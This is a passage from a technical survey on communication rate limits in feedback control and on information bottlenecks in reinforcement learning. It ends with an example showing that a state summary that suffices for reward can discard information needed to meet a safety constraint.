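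Uncertainty about the state causes deviation from the target. The controller must take the same action for both ends of the interval, so states starting there end up at least $|a|L$ apart, and at least one of them is $|a|L/2$ or more from the target. This limit holds however the controller chooses its actions.

The rate is an average over steps, so it need not be a whole number. For $a = 1.5$ the limit is 0.585 bits per step. Without disturbances, a link that carries one bit on two of every three steps is enough, because the uncertainty grows by a factor of $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ over three steps and the two bits divide it by 4.

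### Several variables

When the state has several components, a matrix $A$ takes the place of $a$, and the magnitudes of its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ give the long-run growth factors in different directions. The data-rate theorem then requires

$$R > \sum_{i\,:\,|\lambda_i| > 1} \log_2 |\lambda_i|$$

Kostina and Hassibi (2016), in *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*, review the history of the lower limit on the data rate. The first results covered one variable and bounded disturbances. In 2004, Tatikonda and Mitter extended the limit to several variables, and Nair and Evans showed that the same rate is necessary and sufficient to keep the mean-square deviation bounded when disturbances are unbounded.

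A system with eigenvalues 3, 1.5 and 0.5 needs more than $1.585 + 0.585 = 2.17$ bits per step. The third component needs none. It halves at every step, so if it starts at its target, disturbances of at most 1 never push it further away than 2. (A stable component that the sensors cannot see is often harmless for the same reason.)

Calculating the bit rate from volume instead of from the unstable directions gives too low an answer here. The volume of the box of possible states grows by a factor of $3 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 = 2.25$ per step, which suggests that 1.17 bits per step would be enough. At 1.5 bits per step the volume would shrink, but only because the box would get thinner in the stable direction while it kept getting longer in the unstable ones.

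Kostina and Hassibi explain that if disturbances are unbounded, an encoder with a fixed, finite set of intervals fails no matter how many bits it sends per step. Eventually a large disturbance carries the state far beyond the outermost interval boundary, and the controller can't tell from the message how far. One remedy is an adaptive encoder, which widens its intervals when the state is far from the target and narrows them when it is close. Another is to vary the message length, with short messages for common states and longer ones for rare states.

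### The price of precision

The data-rate theorem gives only the bit rate needed to keep the deviation finite, and a finite deviation can still be very large. Linear-quadratic control has the stricter goal of keeping the average of the squared deviations and squared actions low. When the disturbances are Gaussian, the problem is called LQG control.

In the scalar case, let $D$ be the mean-square error of the controller's estimate after each message, and $W$ the variance of the disturbance. Before the next message arrives, the error grows to $a^2 D + W$. For a Gaussian variable, $R$ bits can reduce the mean-square error by a factor of at most $2^{2R}$. Holding the error at $D$ therefore takes

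$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{a^2 D + W}{D} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(a^2 + \frac{W}{D}\right)$$

$D$ measures the error in the estimate, which differs from the control cost. If actions are free, the controller cancels the deviation it expects, and what remains has a mean square of $a^2 D + W$. For $a = 2$ and $W = 1$:

| Error of the estimate, $D$ | Mean-square deviation of the state | Bits per step |
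|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 5 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.90 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 3.35 |

The required rate falls towards 1 bit per step, the limit from the data-rate theorem, as the tolerated error grows. Near that limit, raising the rate from 1.02 to 1.16 bits cuts the deviation from 41 to 5, while the last 1.45 bits in the table only cut it from 1.4 to 1.04. No rate brings the deviation below 1, because the controller can't respond to a disturbance before it happens.

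Actual messages need somewhat more bits than the formula gives, because the encoder can't gather states into long blocks. The formula measures the directed information from states to actions,

$$I(X^T \to U^T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(X^t; U_t \mid U^{t-1})$$

where $X^t$ and $U^t$ are the states and actions up to step $t$. Each term counts what an action reveals about the states so far, beyond what earlier actions already revealed. Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter (2015), in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information*, report that the best variable-length code needs at least this many bits per step and, with one variable, less than about 1.75 bits more. The second row of the table therefore needs between 1.16 and 2.92 bits on average.

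With several variables, a designer must also decide how to divide the bits among them. Tanaka and colleagues show that an optimal LQG policy has three stages. A "virtual sensor" measures certain weighted sums of the state variables and deliberately adds Gaussian noise. A Kalman filter, which is the exact belief update for linear systems with Gaussian noise, turns these measurements into an estimate. The controller then acts as if the estimate were the true state. Semidefinite programming, an efficiently solvable type of optimization, gives the weights and noise levels.

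They apply it to a randomly generated system with four variables:

| Tolerated cost | Least bits per step | Weighted sums measured | Noise variance on the first sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 6.13 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 3.27 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 80 | 1.60 | 1 | 1.78 |

The first weighted sum is almost the same in all three cases. As the rate falls, the sensor measures this sum less precisely and stops measuring the others. The sum involves all four variables, so a designer who deleted variables one at a time to save bits would not find this compression. With no limit on the cost, the minimum rate is 1.17 bits per step, as the data-rate theorem predicts.

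So far the encoder has seen the true state. Kostina and Hassibi extend the analysis to an encoder that sees only noisy measurements, provided that all the noise is Gaussian. The encoder first computes its best estimate of the state, then sends a compressed version of the gap between that estimate and the controller's. Suppose the measurements in the scalar example have a noise variance of 1. The encoder's estimate then has a mean-square error of 0.81, and the controller's error can't be smaller than that over any link. Holding the controller's total error at 1 now takes 2.23 bits per step instead of 1.16, because the compression may add an error of only 0.19.

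The controller may also have its own sensor. *Minimum Rate For Partially Observable Linear System with Side Information* (2026) treats this case and counts only the information that the messages add to what the controller already has. If the encoder again sees the true state and the controller has a crude sensor with a noise variance of 5, the required rate for an error of 1 falls from 1.16 to 0.66 bits per step, because the sensor reduces the uncertainty before each message from 5 to 2.5. If an error of 3.8 is acceptable, the controller needs no messages at all. This doesn't violate the data-rate theorem, since at that error the sensor itself provides about 1.05 bits per step.

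For nonlinear systems there is no such formula, but directed information still determines the rate approximately. Let $F$ be the least directed information per step that achieves a given average cost. Atay and colleagues prove that over a long run the least average message length $R$ satisfies

$$F \le R \le F + \log_2(F + 3.4) + 2$$

up to a term that vanishes as the run gets longer. If $F$ is 100 bits, 108.7 are enough, so the bounds are close together. If $F$ is 1 bit, the guarantee is only 5.1. The proof shows that a suitable code exists but doesn't supply a practical one. Computing $F$ is also expensive, and their own numerical example covers just four steps.

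### Staying inside a set

An average cost does not show how often the state reaches dangerous values. In the second row of the scalar table, the state has a standard deviation of about 2.2. If the state is Gaussian and a deviation of more than 5 means a crash, the system crashes on about one step in 40.

Invariance entropy, which Colonius and Kawan introduced in 2009, is the least rate that keeps a system inside a given set. Let $N(T)$ be the smallest number of action sequences of length $T$ such that, from every starting state in the set, at least one of them keeps the state in the set throughout. The invariance entropy is

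$$h = \lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T} \log_2 N(T)$$

In $T$ steps, a link with $R$ bits per step can select among at most $2^{RT}$ sequences, so $R$ must be at least $h$.

In the system $x_{t+1} = 2x_t + u_t$ with a safe set from −1 to 1, the distance between two states doubles at each step if they receive the same actions. If both are still in the set after $T$ steps, they started at most $2/2^T$ apart. Keeping every starting state in the set therefore takes at least $2^T$ action sequences, so $h$ is at least 1 bit per step. One bit is also enough, because the encoder can send the sign of the state and the controller can choose −1 if the state is positive and +1 if it is negative. For example, a state of 0.8 moves to $1.6 - 1 = 0.6$.

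This version of the rate question is the closest to safety because the state must stay in the set at every step, from every starting state. Even an unlimited rate may not be enough if the actions are too weak. For example, if no action can exceed 0.9 in size, a state of 1 moves to at least 1.1 however much the controller knows. With even tiny disturbances, one bit per step is too few, as the interval calculation showed. If the disturbances are Gaussian, no rate can keep the state in a bounded set forever, so a designer who wants a strict guarantee has to assume that the disturbances are bounded.

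For linear systems, the sum over unstable eigenvalues gives the critical rate both for stability and for keeping the state in a set. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that stability and keeping the state in a set are fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems. For example, the system $x_{t+1} = x_t^2 + u_t$ needs no messages near zero, because squaring a small number makes it smaller. But if the safe set runs from 1 to 2, squaring at least doubles the distance between any two states in it, so the controller needs at least 1 bit per step. A rate calculated for one operating point can therefore be too low for another range of states.

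### When the link makes errors

Shannon capacity is the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages with arbitrarily small error probability, if the sender uses long enough blocks. Long blocks take time, and an unstable system keeps moving while the controller waits.

Suppose a link sends a 100-bit packet at every step and loses 30% of the packets at random. Its capacity is 70 bits per step, while the data-rate theorem requires only slightly more than 1 for a system with $a = 2$. But a run of $k$ lost packets has probability $0.3^k$, and during that run an uncorrected disturbance grows by a factor of $2^k$, so its square grows by $4^k$. Such runs contribute to the mean-square deviation in proportion to $(0.3 \times 4)^k = 1.2^k$, which increases with $k$, so the mean-square deviation grows without limit despite the large capacity. If the link lost only 20% of its packets, the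 factor would be $0.8^k$ and the mean-square deviation would stay bounded.

*The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* (Sahai and Mitter, 2006) identifies anytime capacity as the quantity that matters here. The receiver keeps revising its guesses about old bits as new signals arrive. The anytime capacity for a reliability $\alpha$ is the highest rate at which the probability of still being wrong about a bit sent $d$ steps ago falls at least as fast as $2^{-\alpha d}$. The effect of such an error grows over those $d$ steps, so its probability must fall faster than its effect grows. To bound the average of $|x|^\eta$, the channel needs an anytime capacity above $\log_2|a|$ at a reliability of roughly $\eta \log_2 |a|$. Bounding the mean-square deviation in the packet example ($\eta = 2$) requires a reliability of 2. Losing 30% of packets gives a reliability of about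 1.7, which is too low, and losing 20% gives about 2.3, which is high enough.

Even when its mean square is bounded, the deviation has a heavy tail. With 20% losses, the probability of a deviation beyond $m$ falls roughly as $m^{-2.3}$, so a deviation ten times as large is only about 200 times rarer. Sahai and Mitter prove that a power law like this is the best achievable if the channel is memoryless and has no zero-error capacity with feedback, meaning it can't carry any positive rate without some chance of error. If the controller in the example acts ten times a second, a run of ten lost packets occurs about once every two weeks and multiplies an uncorrected disturbance by about a thousand. The system meets its mean-square target but would not stay in a bounded safe set indefinitely.

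Limited memory can make this worse. Sahai and Mitter note that a controller that remembers only its last $k$ messages, each from a finite alphabet, has finitely many possible actions unless it randomizes. Once the deviation is large enough, none of those actions can bring the state back.

The second part of *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that when a system has several unstable variables, each unstable eigenvalue requires its own reliable stream of messages. To keep the mean square bounded, the probability of an error about a component with eigenvalue 3 must fall by a factor of roughly 9 with each step of delay. For an eigenvalue of 1.5, a factor of about 2.25 is enough. An encoder should therefore protect the bits about the faster-growing component more strongly.

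### From bits to reward

One can also start from a given sensor and ask how much reward it makes possible. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli published upper bounds of this kind for robots in 2023, first for a single decision and then for several steps by dynamic programming. The basic idea is visible in a simple bound for one decision. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let $r_0$ be the best expected reward without the sensor, and let $r$ be the best with it. Then

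$$r \log_2 \frac{r}{r_0} + (1-r)\log_2\frac{1-r}{1-r_0} \le I(S;O)$$

where $S$ is the hidden state and $O$ the observation. To see why, imagine replacing each observation with one from an unrelated copy of the world. The agent could then earn at most $r_0$ on average. The mutual information measures how far the real situation differs from this imagined one, and by the data-processing inequality the rewards cannot differ by more than that.

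Suppose an agent in the tiger problem earns 1 for naming the tiger's door and 0 otherwise. One report carries 0.39 bits and $r_0$ is 0.5, so the bound gives $r \le 0.85$. The agent achieves exactly 0.85 by naming the door the report indicates.

With the problem's original payoffs, the same bound gives no useful limit. After the payoffs are rescaled from [−100, 10] to [0, 1], an agent with only one decision gets 0.9 by listening. For any sensor with more than 0.15 bits, the bound allows $r = 1$, meaning the agent wins the prize every time. The true gain from one report is zero, but the bound is higher because it also counts bits that don't change the decision.

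Bounds also don't tell a designer what to send. For a system with finitely many states and a link with $R$ bits per step, dynamic programming can answer this in principle. Let $b$ be the controller's belief just before a message arrives. The designer chooses a rule $q$ that assigns one of $2^R$ messages to each state, and a rule $\mu$ that assigns an action to each message:

$$J_t(b) = \min_{q,\,\mu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[c\big(X_t, \mu(q(X_t))\big) + J_{t+1}(b')\right]$$

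Here $c$ is the immediate cost, $J_t$ the lowest expected total cost from step $t$ on, and $b'$ the controller's belief before the next message. The second term accounts for information that matters only later, such as the taxi passenger's destination before the pick-up. *Optimal Privacy-Aware Co-Design of Quantizer and Controller in Networked Control Systems* (2026) derives coupled equations on belief states for choosing the encoder and the controller together, with a penalty for leaking private information. Solving such equations quickly comes to require a lot of computation. With ten states, three actions and a one-bit link, there are already $2^{10} \times 3^2 = 9{,}216$ pairs of encoder and controller rules to compare for each belief.

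Charalambous, Louka and Stavrou (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Meta Dynamic Programming for Signalling and Control of POMDPs*, use related equations for a different problem. Their controller's actions must also signal a message to a receiver who sees only the observations, as when a drone's movements carry a code. They maximize the information that flows from actions to observations while keeping the average cost below a limit. Without seeing the actions, the receiver can't be sure of the controller's belief, so the state of the dynamic program is a probability distribution over beliefs. Their version with a rate constraint sets a minimum on the information the actions send out, whereas a limited link sets a maximum on the information the controller receives. Without signalling, the actions become predictable from the observations, the distribution reduces to a single belief, and the equations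 become the usual ones for a POMDP.

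## What do trained information bottlenecks keep and discard?

Searching over every possible encoder is infeasible beyond a handful of states, so designers usually train one. They pick an objective that rewards keeping some information and penalises keeping the rest, and an optimiser finds an encoder that scores well on it. The information the encoder keeps therefore depends on what the objective rewards.

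### The bottleneck objective

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. It takes an input $X$, a target $Y$ that the designer cares about, and a code $Z$ computed from $X$ alone. The encoder $p(z \mid x)$ should minimise

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

The parameter $\beta$ is the number of bits about the input that the designer would pay for one bit about the target. By the data-processing inequality, $I(Z;Y)$ can't exceed $I(X;Z)$, so for $\beta \le 1$ an encoder that keeps nothing is already optimal. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the code approaches the smallest one that preserves everything $X$ reveals about $Y$. (Some later papers put the weight on the other term, so that a larger $\beta$ means more compression.)

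In the tiger problem, let $X$ be the first two reports and $Y$ the tiger's position. A code that stores both reports in order carries 1.82 bits about them. Merging "left, right" with "right, left" reduces this to 1.56 bits, but the code still carries 0.60 bits about the tiger. With a large $\beta$, the bottleneck makes this merge and so keeps only the lead of left reports over right reports, without using any information about doors or payoffs.

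The bottleneck is rate-distortion theory with one particular distortion measure. Write $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y)\log_2 \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal. Because $Z$ depends on nothing but $X$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y \mid z)\big)\big] = I(X;Y) - I(Z;Y)$$

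The left side measures how much compression worsens predictions of $Y$ on average. Shannon left the distortion measure open, and here the designer determines it by choosing $Y$.

### Putting a price on the bits a policy uses

An agent needs good actions more than it needs good predictions. Tishby and Polani (2011) and Rubin, Shamir and Tishby (2012) therefore traded information against expected value. For one decision, let $U(s,a)$ be the value of action $a$ in state $s$. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ should maximise

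$$\mathbb{E}[U(S,A)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\, I(S;A)$$

The mutual information measures how much the agent's actions depend on the state, and $1/\beta$ is the penalty per bit, in units of reward.

To find the best policy, note that $I(S;A)$ is the smallest value of $\mathbb{E}[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi(\cdot \mid S) \,\|\, q)]$ over all distributions $q$ on actions. The minimum occurs when $q(a)$ is the overall frequency of action $a$. One can therefore maximise over $\pi$ and $q$ together. Hold $q$ fixed and define

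$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{q(a)\, 2^{\beta U(s,a)}}{N(s)}, \qquad N(s) = \sum_{a} q(a)\, 2^{\beta U(s,a)}$$

Substituting $U(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log_2 \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)N(s)}{q(a)}$ into the objective for a single state gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[U(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log_2\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{q(a)}\right] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log_2 N(s) - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

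Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. This soft policy starts from the default frequencies $q$ and shifts probability towards actions that are good in the current state. The designer then resets $q$ to the overall action frequencies under this policy and repeats both steps until $\pi$ and $q$ stop changing. This is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm.

A taxi driver must choose between two equally likely destinations and earns 20 for the right one. By symmetry, $q$ is one half for each road.

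| Price of a bit | Chance of the right road | Bits used | Average fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.003 | 10.7 |
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 13.3 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 18.8 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 19.98 |

When the penalty per bit is high, the driver nearly ignores the destination, and as the penalty falls, the policy approaches the usual optimal one. In between, the driver acts partly at random, which uses fewer bits. This is the same tradeoff as in Shannon's coin-flip problem, since a driver who errs with probability $D$ uses $1 - H(D)$ bits.

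Over several steps, $U(s,a)$ becomes the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and that value already subtracts the cost of future bits. For a fixed $q$,

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log_2 \sum_a q(a)\, 2^{\beta\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) V(s')\right]}$$

Fixing $q$ as the uniform distribution gives maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the basis of the widely used Soft Actor-Critic algorithm.

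### A fair coin against a rare hazard

Suppose that at each step a warehouse robot's sensors show the colour of a lamp and, independently, whether a floor hatch ahead is open. The lamp is red or green with equal probability and has no bearing on the robot's work. The hatch is open with probability 0.001. Driving into an open hatch incurs a loss of 10,000, and stopping incurs a loss of 50. The robot's code can take only two values, so it can record the lamp or the hatch but not both.

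| What the code records | Bits about the sensor readings | Expected cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp | 1 | 10 |
| The hatch | 0.011 | 0.05 |

The hatch reading carries so few bits because the hatch is almost always closed, so $H(0.001) \approx 0.0114$. If the bottleneck's target is the full set of readings, it keeps the lamp reading. The robot's best policy with that code is to drive on every time, at an expected cost of $0.001 \times 10{,}000 = 10$. If the target is expected cost, the encoder keeps the hatch reading, and the robot's only cost comes from stopping once in a thousand steps.

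A larger code has room for both but may not fix the problem in practice. Omitting the hatch from an otherwise perfect code loses only 1.1% of the information, and a training run that estimates mutual information from samples can easily miss a difference that small. Making the hatch the target works, but the designer must already know which hazard to specify.

Weighing bits against cost protects the hatch much better, though not completely. With these costs, the soft policy ignores the hatch only if the penalty per bit exceeds about 2,600. At a penalty of 1,000, it stops for 97% of open hatches and drives into the other 3%, and it also stops for 2.7% of closed ones. No finite $\beta$ removes all misses, because the formula gives every action with a positive default frequency a positive probability in every state.

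### Three objectives and two counterexamples

Many learned encoders maximise mutual information between quantities that the agent can record, with no reference to reward. In 2021 Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, examined three such objectives. They call an objective sufficient if every representation that maximises it separates any two states with different optimal action values. (This is the middle level of the abstraction hierarchy, at which Q-learning still converges to an optimal policy.)

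| Objective | What the encoder maximises | Sufficient for every reward function? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | $I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t)$ | Yes |
| State-only | $I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t)$ | No |
| Inverse | $I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t)$ | No |

The proof for the forward objective has two steps. First, if the current code and action are as informative as possible about the next code, they are also as informative as possible about the return. Second, given the code and action, the original state adds nothing to the prediction of the return, so the code determines the value of every action. However, the encoder also keeps everything else that is predictable, even if it is irrelevant to the task. It can discard noise that is drawn independently at each step.

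The state-only objective fails because it leaves out the action. In the counterexample, states $s_0$ and $s_3$ lead to the same two successors, one of which earns a reward, but reaching the reward takes a different action from each. The data come from a policy that picks both actions equally often, so the two states have the same distribution over next states. Suppose the two successors lead back to $s_0$ or $s_3$ and all four states are equally common. The full representation then has a state-only score of $2 - 1 = 1$ bit. Merging $s_0$ and $s_3$ gives $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ bit, so the objective scores them equally. The forward score falls from 2 bits to 1 after merging. Planning with the merged representation earned a return of 0.5, half the optimum.

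The inverse objective trains the encoder to keep whatever helps infer which action the agent took. Its counterexample also has two starting states that need opposite actions. Each later state is reachable by only one of the two actions, so the later state reveals the action even if the code merges the starting states. With those states merged, the agent again earned half the optimal return. Requiring the code to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't help, because both starting states have the same reward and the difference appears only a step later.

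Rakelly and colleagues then tested the objectives on images from a simple video game in which a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit. The reward is positive for a catch and negative for a miss. In a variant, the paddle has a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. For each objective, they trained an encoder on 50,000 transitions from a random policy, froze it, and trained a Soft Actor-Critic agent on its codes. They also trained decoders to recover the game's variables from the codes, both on a plain background and on one with randomly placed coloured circles.

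| Variable | Objective | Decoding error, plain background | Decoding error, with circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit position | Forward | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Fruit position | Inverse | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Gripper | Forward | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Gripper | State-only | 0.46 | 0.50 |

In the fruit-catching game, the agent can't influence the fruit, so the inverse objective does little to preserve information about it. Agents trained on the inverse code learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. A single action sets the gripper regardless of its previous position, so the gripper's current state doesn't help predict its future under a random policy. The state-only code lost almost all information about the gripper, with an error near chance, and the agent could only move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. Agents using the forward code played well in every case, although the gripper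 could be recovered from that code far less precisely than the fruit.

The theory assumes that the encoder sees the full state, that the data cover all states and that the optimiser finds an exact maximum. The last assumption matters for rare hazards, because a forward encoder that falls 0.011 bits short of its maximum may have lost nothing important or may have lost the information that the hatch is open. The authors note that an insufficient objective can harm an agent but need not.

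### Bottleneck controllers from 2019 to 2021

The first robot controllers of this kind were designed for robustness. In 2019 Pacelli and Majumdar designed a small set of task-relevant variables together with a policy that uses only those variables, and penalized the information these variables carry about the full state. In simulations, including one of a spring-legged runner heading for a goal, the policy tolerated measurement errors they had not modelled in the design. Their 2020 version learned from images by reinforcement learning. In simulated grasping and ball catching, its policies were often more robust to sensor noise and irrelevant visual changes than those of a standard policy-gradient method.

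Abel and colleagues (2019) treated state abstraction as lossy compression for an agent that learns from an expert. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, they solved the problem with a Blahut–Arimoto scheme and based the distortion on the expert's demonstrations. This distortion doesn't penalize merging states in which the expert behaves identically, so the resulting groups may be too coarse for planning, as with any grouping by best action alone.

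In 2021 Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine extended the information bottleneck from single steps to whole episodes. Their method, robust predictable control, trains a policy alongside a model that predicts the agent's next code from its current code and action. The agent is penalized only for the part of each new code that the model did not predict. It can use fewer bits by remembering earlier information, and also by changing its behavior to stay where little unexpected happens, for example by taking a longer corridor with nobody in it. Eysenbach and colleagues reported up to five times the reward of a standard information bottleneck.

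Those systems compress the information behind a policy. An agent might instead compress its model of the world, and in 2020 Berger and Machens, in *Compact task representations as a normative model for higher-order brain activity*, worked out how the two differ. They start from the full history $H$ and look for the smallest summary $Z$. Primes mark values at the next step. Model compression minimises $I(Z;H)$ while preserving everything the history reveals about the next observation and the next summary:

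$$I(Z', O'; H \mid A) = I(Z', O'; Z \mid A)$$

Policy compression assumes that the agent has already found an optimal policy, and preserves actions in place of observations:

$$I(Z', A; H \mid O') = I(Z', A; Z \mid O')$$

Model compression and policy compression kept different information when applied to an experiment in which a monkey feels a vibration, waits three seconds, feels another, and reports which had the higher frequency. Model compression kept every moment of the wait separate, because the time elapsed predicts when the second vibration will come. After the second vibration, it kept only two states, one for each correct answer. Policy compression merged all the moments of the wait and kept only the first frequency.

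Policy compression sometimes keeps information about time. In another experiment, a mouse hears a tone that indicates which of two water spouts to lick, then must wait for a signal before licking. If the wait has a fixed length, the best policy starts preparing the lick before the signal, so the compressed memory has to track elapsed time. If the length is random, preparation starts after the signal and the memory needs to hold only the side. Recorded activity in the mouse's frontal cortex likewise changes during a fixed wait and stays level during a random one. The change is more gradual than the model predicts, which Berger and Machens suggest is a less precise way to keep time that takes fewer resources.

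One procedure for policy compression matches the optimal actions only on observation sequences that occur in the recorded trials. This keeps the summary small, but it may not retain the information needed to act correctly in an emergency that never came up in those trials.

### Recognising the situation and acting well in it

Reinforcement-learning agents often face a hidden context that stays fixed for an episode, such as the weight of a robot's load. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, separate two things that a code $Z$ might preserve about a context $C$. The agent sees a window $O$ of recent states and actions, and computes $Z$ from it. The code is observation sufficient if it keeps everything the window reveals about the context:

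$$I(C;Z) = I(C;O)$$

It is weakly control sufficient if some policy that uses it earns as much on average as an agent that knows the context. It is strongly control sufficient if the optimal value of every action given the code equals the optimal value given the true context:

$$Q^*_Z(s,a,z) = Q^*(s,a,c)$$

An observation-sufficient code may not be control sufficient. Suppose the context decides which of two actions earns +1 and which earns −1, and the window indicates the right one with probability 0.9. A code that stores this indication perfectly gives an average reward of 0.8, compared with 1 for an agent that knows the context. Even a policy that sees the whole window can't earn more than 0.8, so the encoder doesn't cause the shortfall. Control sufficiency in this sense depends on both the sensors and the encoder.

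Gu and colleagues also claim that every strongly control-sufficient code is observation sufficient. Their proof assumes that any two different contexts differ in the optimal value of some action, which need not be true. Suppose the context determines which of two identical empty rooms lies behind a door. The dynamics differ, but every action has the same value in both contexts, so a code can merge them and stay strongly control sufficient while losing the information that identifies the room. Neither property implies the other. The example also undermines their claim that lost context information, $I(C;\tau) - I(C;Z)$ for a full trajectory $\tau$, is zero exactly when the code permits the best return.

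Their algorithm trains the encoder with the bottleneck loss $\beta I(Z;O) - I(C;Z)$ and gives the code to a Soft Actor-Critic agent. The weight $\beta$ on compression starts low and rises during training. The encoder's loss doesn't include rewards, so the code keeps whatever identifies the context, useful or not. They tested the method on six simulated control tasks. Masses (and, in CartPole, pole length) varied between episodes by a factor of 0.75 to 2 in training and 0.5 to 2.5 in testing. One of the seven competing methods gave the agent the uncompressed ten-step window.

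| Task | Bottleneck | Uncompressed window | Best of the other six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 365 | 419 | 384 |
| Hopper | 1,234 | 1,477 | 1,266 |
| Walker2d | 1,652 | 1,742 | 1,763 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,129 | 2,178 | 2,832 |
| Ant | 1,965 | 102 | 1,741 |
| Humanoid | 2,106 | 698 | 2,080 |

These are average returns over five training runs. According to the paper's text, the bottleneck dominates on five of the six tasks, but in the reported results it ranks first on three, and the lead on Humanoid is well within the variation between runs.

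The most informative comparison is with the uncompressed window, which contains everything in the code and more, so it can't be less sufficient. The window did better than the bottleneck on CartPole and Hopper, about as well as any method on Walker2d, and worse than the bottleneck on the other three tasks. It did worst by far on Ant and Humanoid, where each state has many more variables and ten steps of history make a very large input. Although sufficiency determines what a policy could achieve with a representation, that policy may still be hard to learn, and on the larger tasks the bottleneck probably helped by making learning easier.

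### Adjusting the compression during learning

A designer who trains a bottleneck has to choose $\beta$, and a good choice early in training may be a bad one later. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* proposes a rule for changing it. The method compresses pairs of states and actions instead of states alone, so that turning left in one corridor can count as the same move as turning right in its mirror image. Its distortion measure compares the consequences of two pairs:

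$$d\big((s,a),(u,b)\big) = |r(s,a) - r(u,b)| + \gamma\, W\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a), P(\cdot \mid u,b)\big)$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions over next states, computed using $d$ as the distance between pairs at the next step. Two pairs are therefore close if they lead to similar rewards now and later. The encoder update has the same exponential form as the soft policy, with distortion in place of negative value.

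The error in the agent's value estimates is at most

$$\frac{\text{learning error} + \text{abstraction error}}{1-\gamma}$$

The learning error measures how far the agent is from solving the compressed problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the compression distorts the real one. While the learning error is larger, a finer abstraction would not help much. The rule is to start with a coarse abstraction and raise $\beta$ once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

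The table shows how much information the abstractions kept when the agent's policy first became optimal on each of three small problems. Each percentage is the effective number, $2^I$ for $I$ bits, divided by the original number. The share of state-action pairs is the share of states times the share of actions.

| Problem | State–action pairs | Kept by exact merging of pairs | Kept by the adaptive method | States | Actions |
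|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95% | 32% | 37% | 86% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33% | 16% | 67% | 24% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20% | 13% | 37% | 36% |

Most of the saving in Four Rooms, a navigation task, comes from merging places. In Taxi, most of it comes from merging actions, because picking up and dropping off matter only at certain moments. DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key before it can open a door, allows both. The adaptive method keeps less than exact merging because it tolerates errors in value that don't change the best action. The savings look smaller in bits, as in Taxi, where keeping 16% of the pairs still takes about 8.9 of the original 11.6 bits.

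A fourth test used a ring of computers that fail more often when their neighbours are down. A ring of $N$ machines has $2^N$ states, and the agent can reboot one machine at a time. As $N$ grew, the share of information needed for 99% of the best return fell. The codes mostly tracked local patterns of failure. They held 1.2 bits on average about how often each pattern of three adjacent machines occurred, but only 0.3 bits about which machine to reboot.

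All these problems are small, and the method used their exact rewards and transition probabilities. The value bound depends on the abstraction error at the worst state, but the experiments minimise and monitor the average error over all state–action pairs. A guarantee for every state requires dividing an average over states by the probability of the rarest state. If the open hatch accounts for one step in a thousand, an average error of 0.01 allows an error as large as 10 at the hatch.

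## Why can a state that suffices for reward fail for safety?

An information state has to predict the expected reward and its own next value. If the reward leaves out some kind of harm, a summary can meet both conditions exactly and still discard everything the agent has observed about that harm.

Suppose a delivery robot passes a sensor at a hospital entrance that shows whether the floors are wet. Wet and dry days are equally common. Further on, out of sight of the sensor, the robot must choose between a ramp and a lift. The ramp is quicker and earns a reward of 10, while the lift earns 8. On wet days, a robot on the ramp has a 10% chance of sliding into someone. There is no other risk, and a collision doesn't affect the delivery or the reward.

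Each action earns the same reward and leads to the same places after the histories "wet" and "dry", and the ramp earns more after both. A summary that records only the robot's position is therefore an information state. But if the hospital limits the average number of collisions per delivery, the robot needs to remember what it saw at the entrance.

| Limit on collisions per delivery | Best reward if the robot remembers the floor | Best reward with the position alone |
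|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| 0 | 9 | 8 |

With a limit of 0.01 collisions per delivery, a robot that remembers whether the floor is wet can take the ramp on every dry day and on one wet day in five. A robot that knows only its position has to treat all days alike, so it can take the ramp on only one day in five. If it always took the ramp, it would cause 0.05 collisions per delivery, five times the limit.

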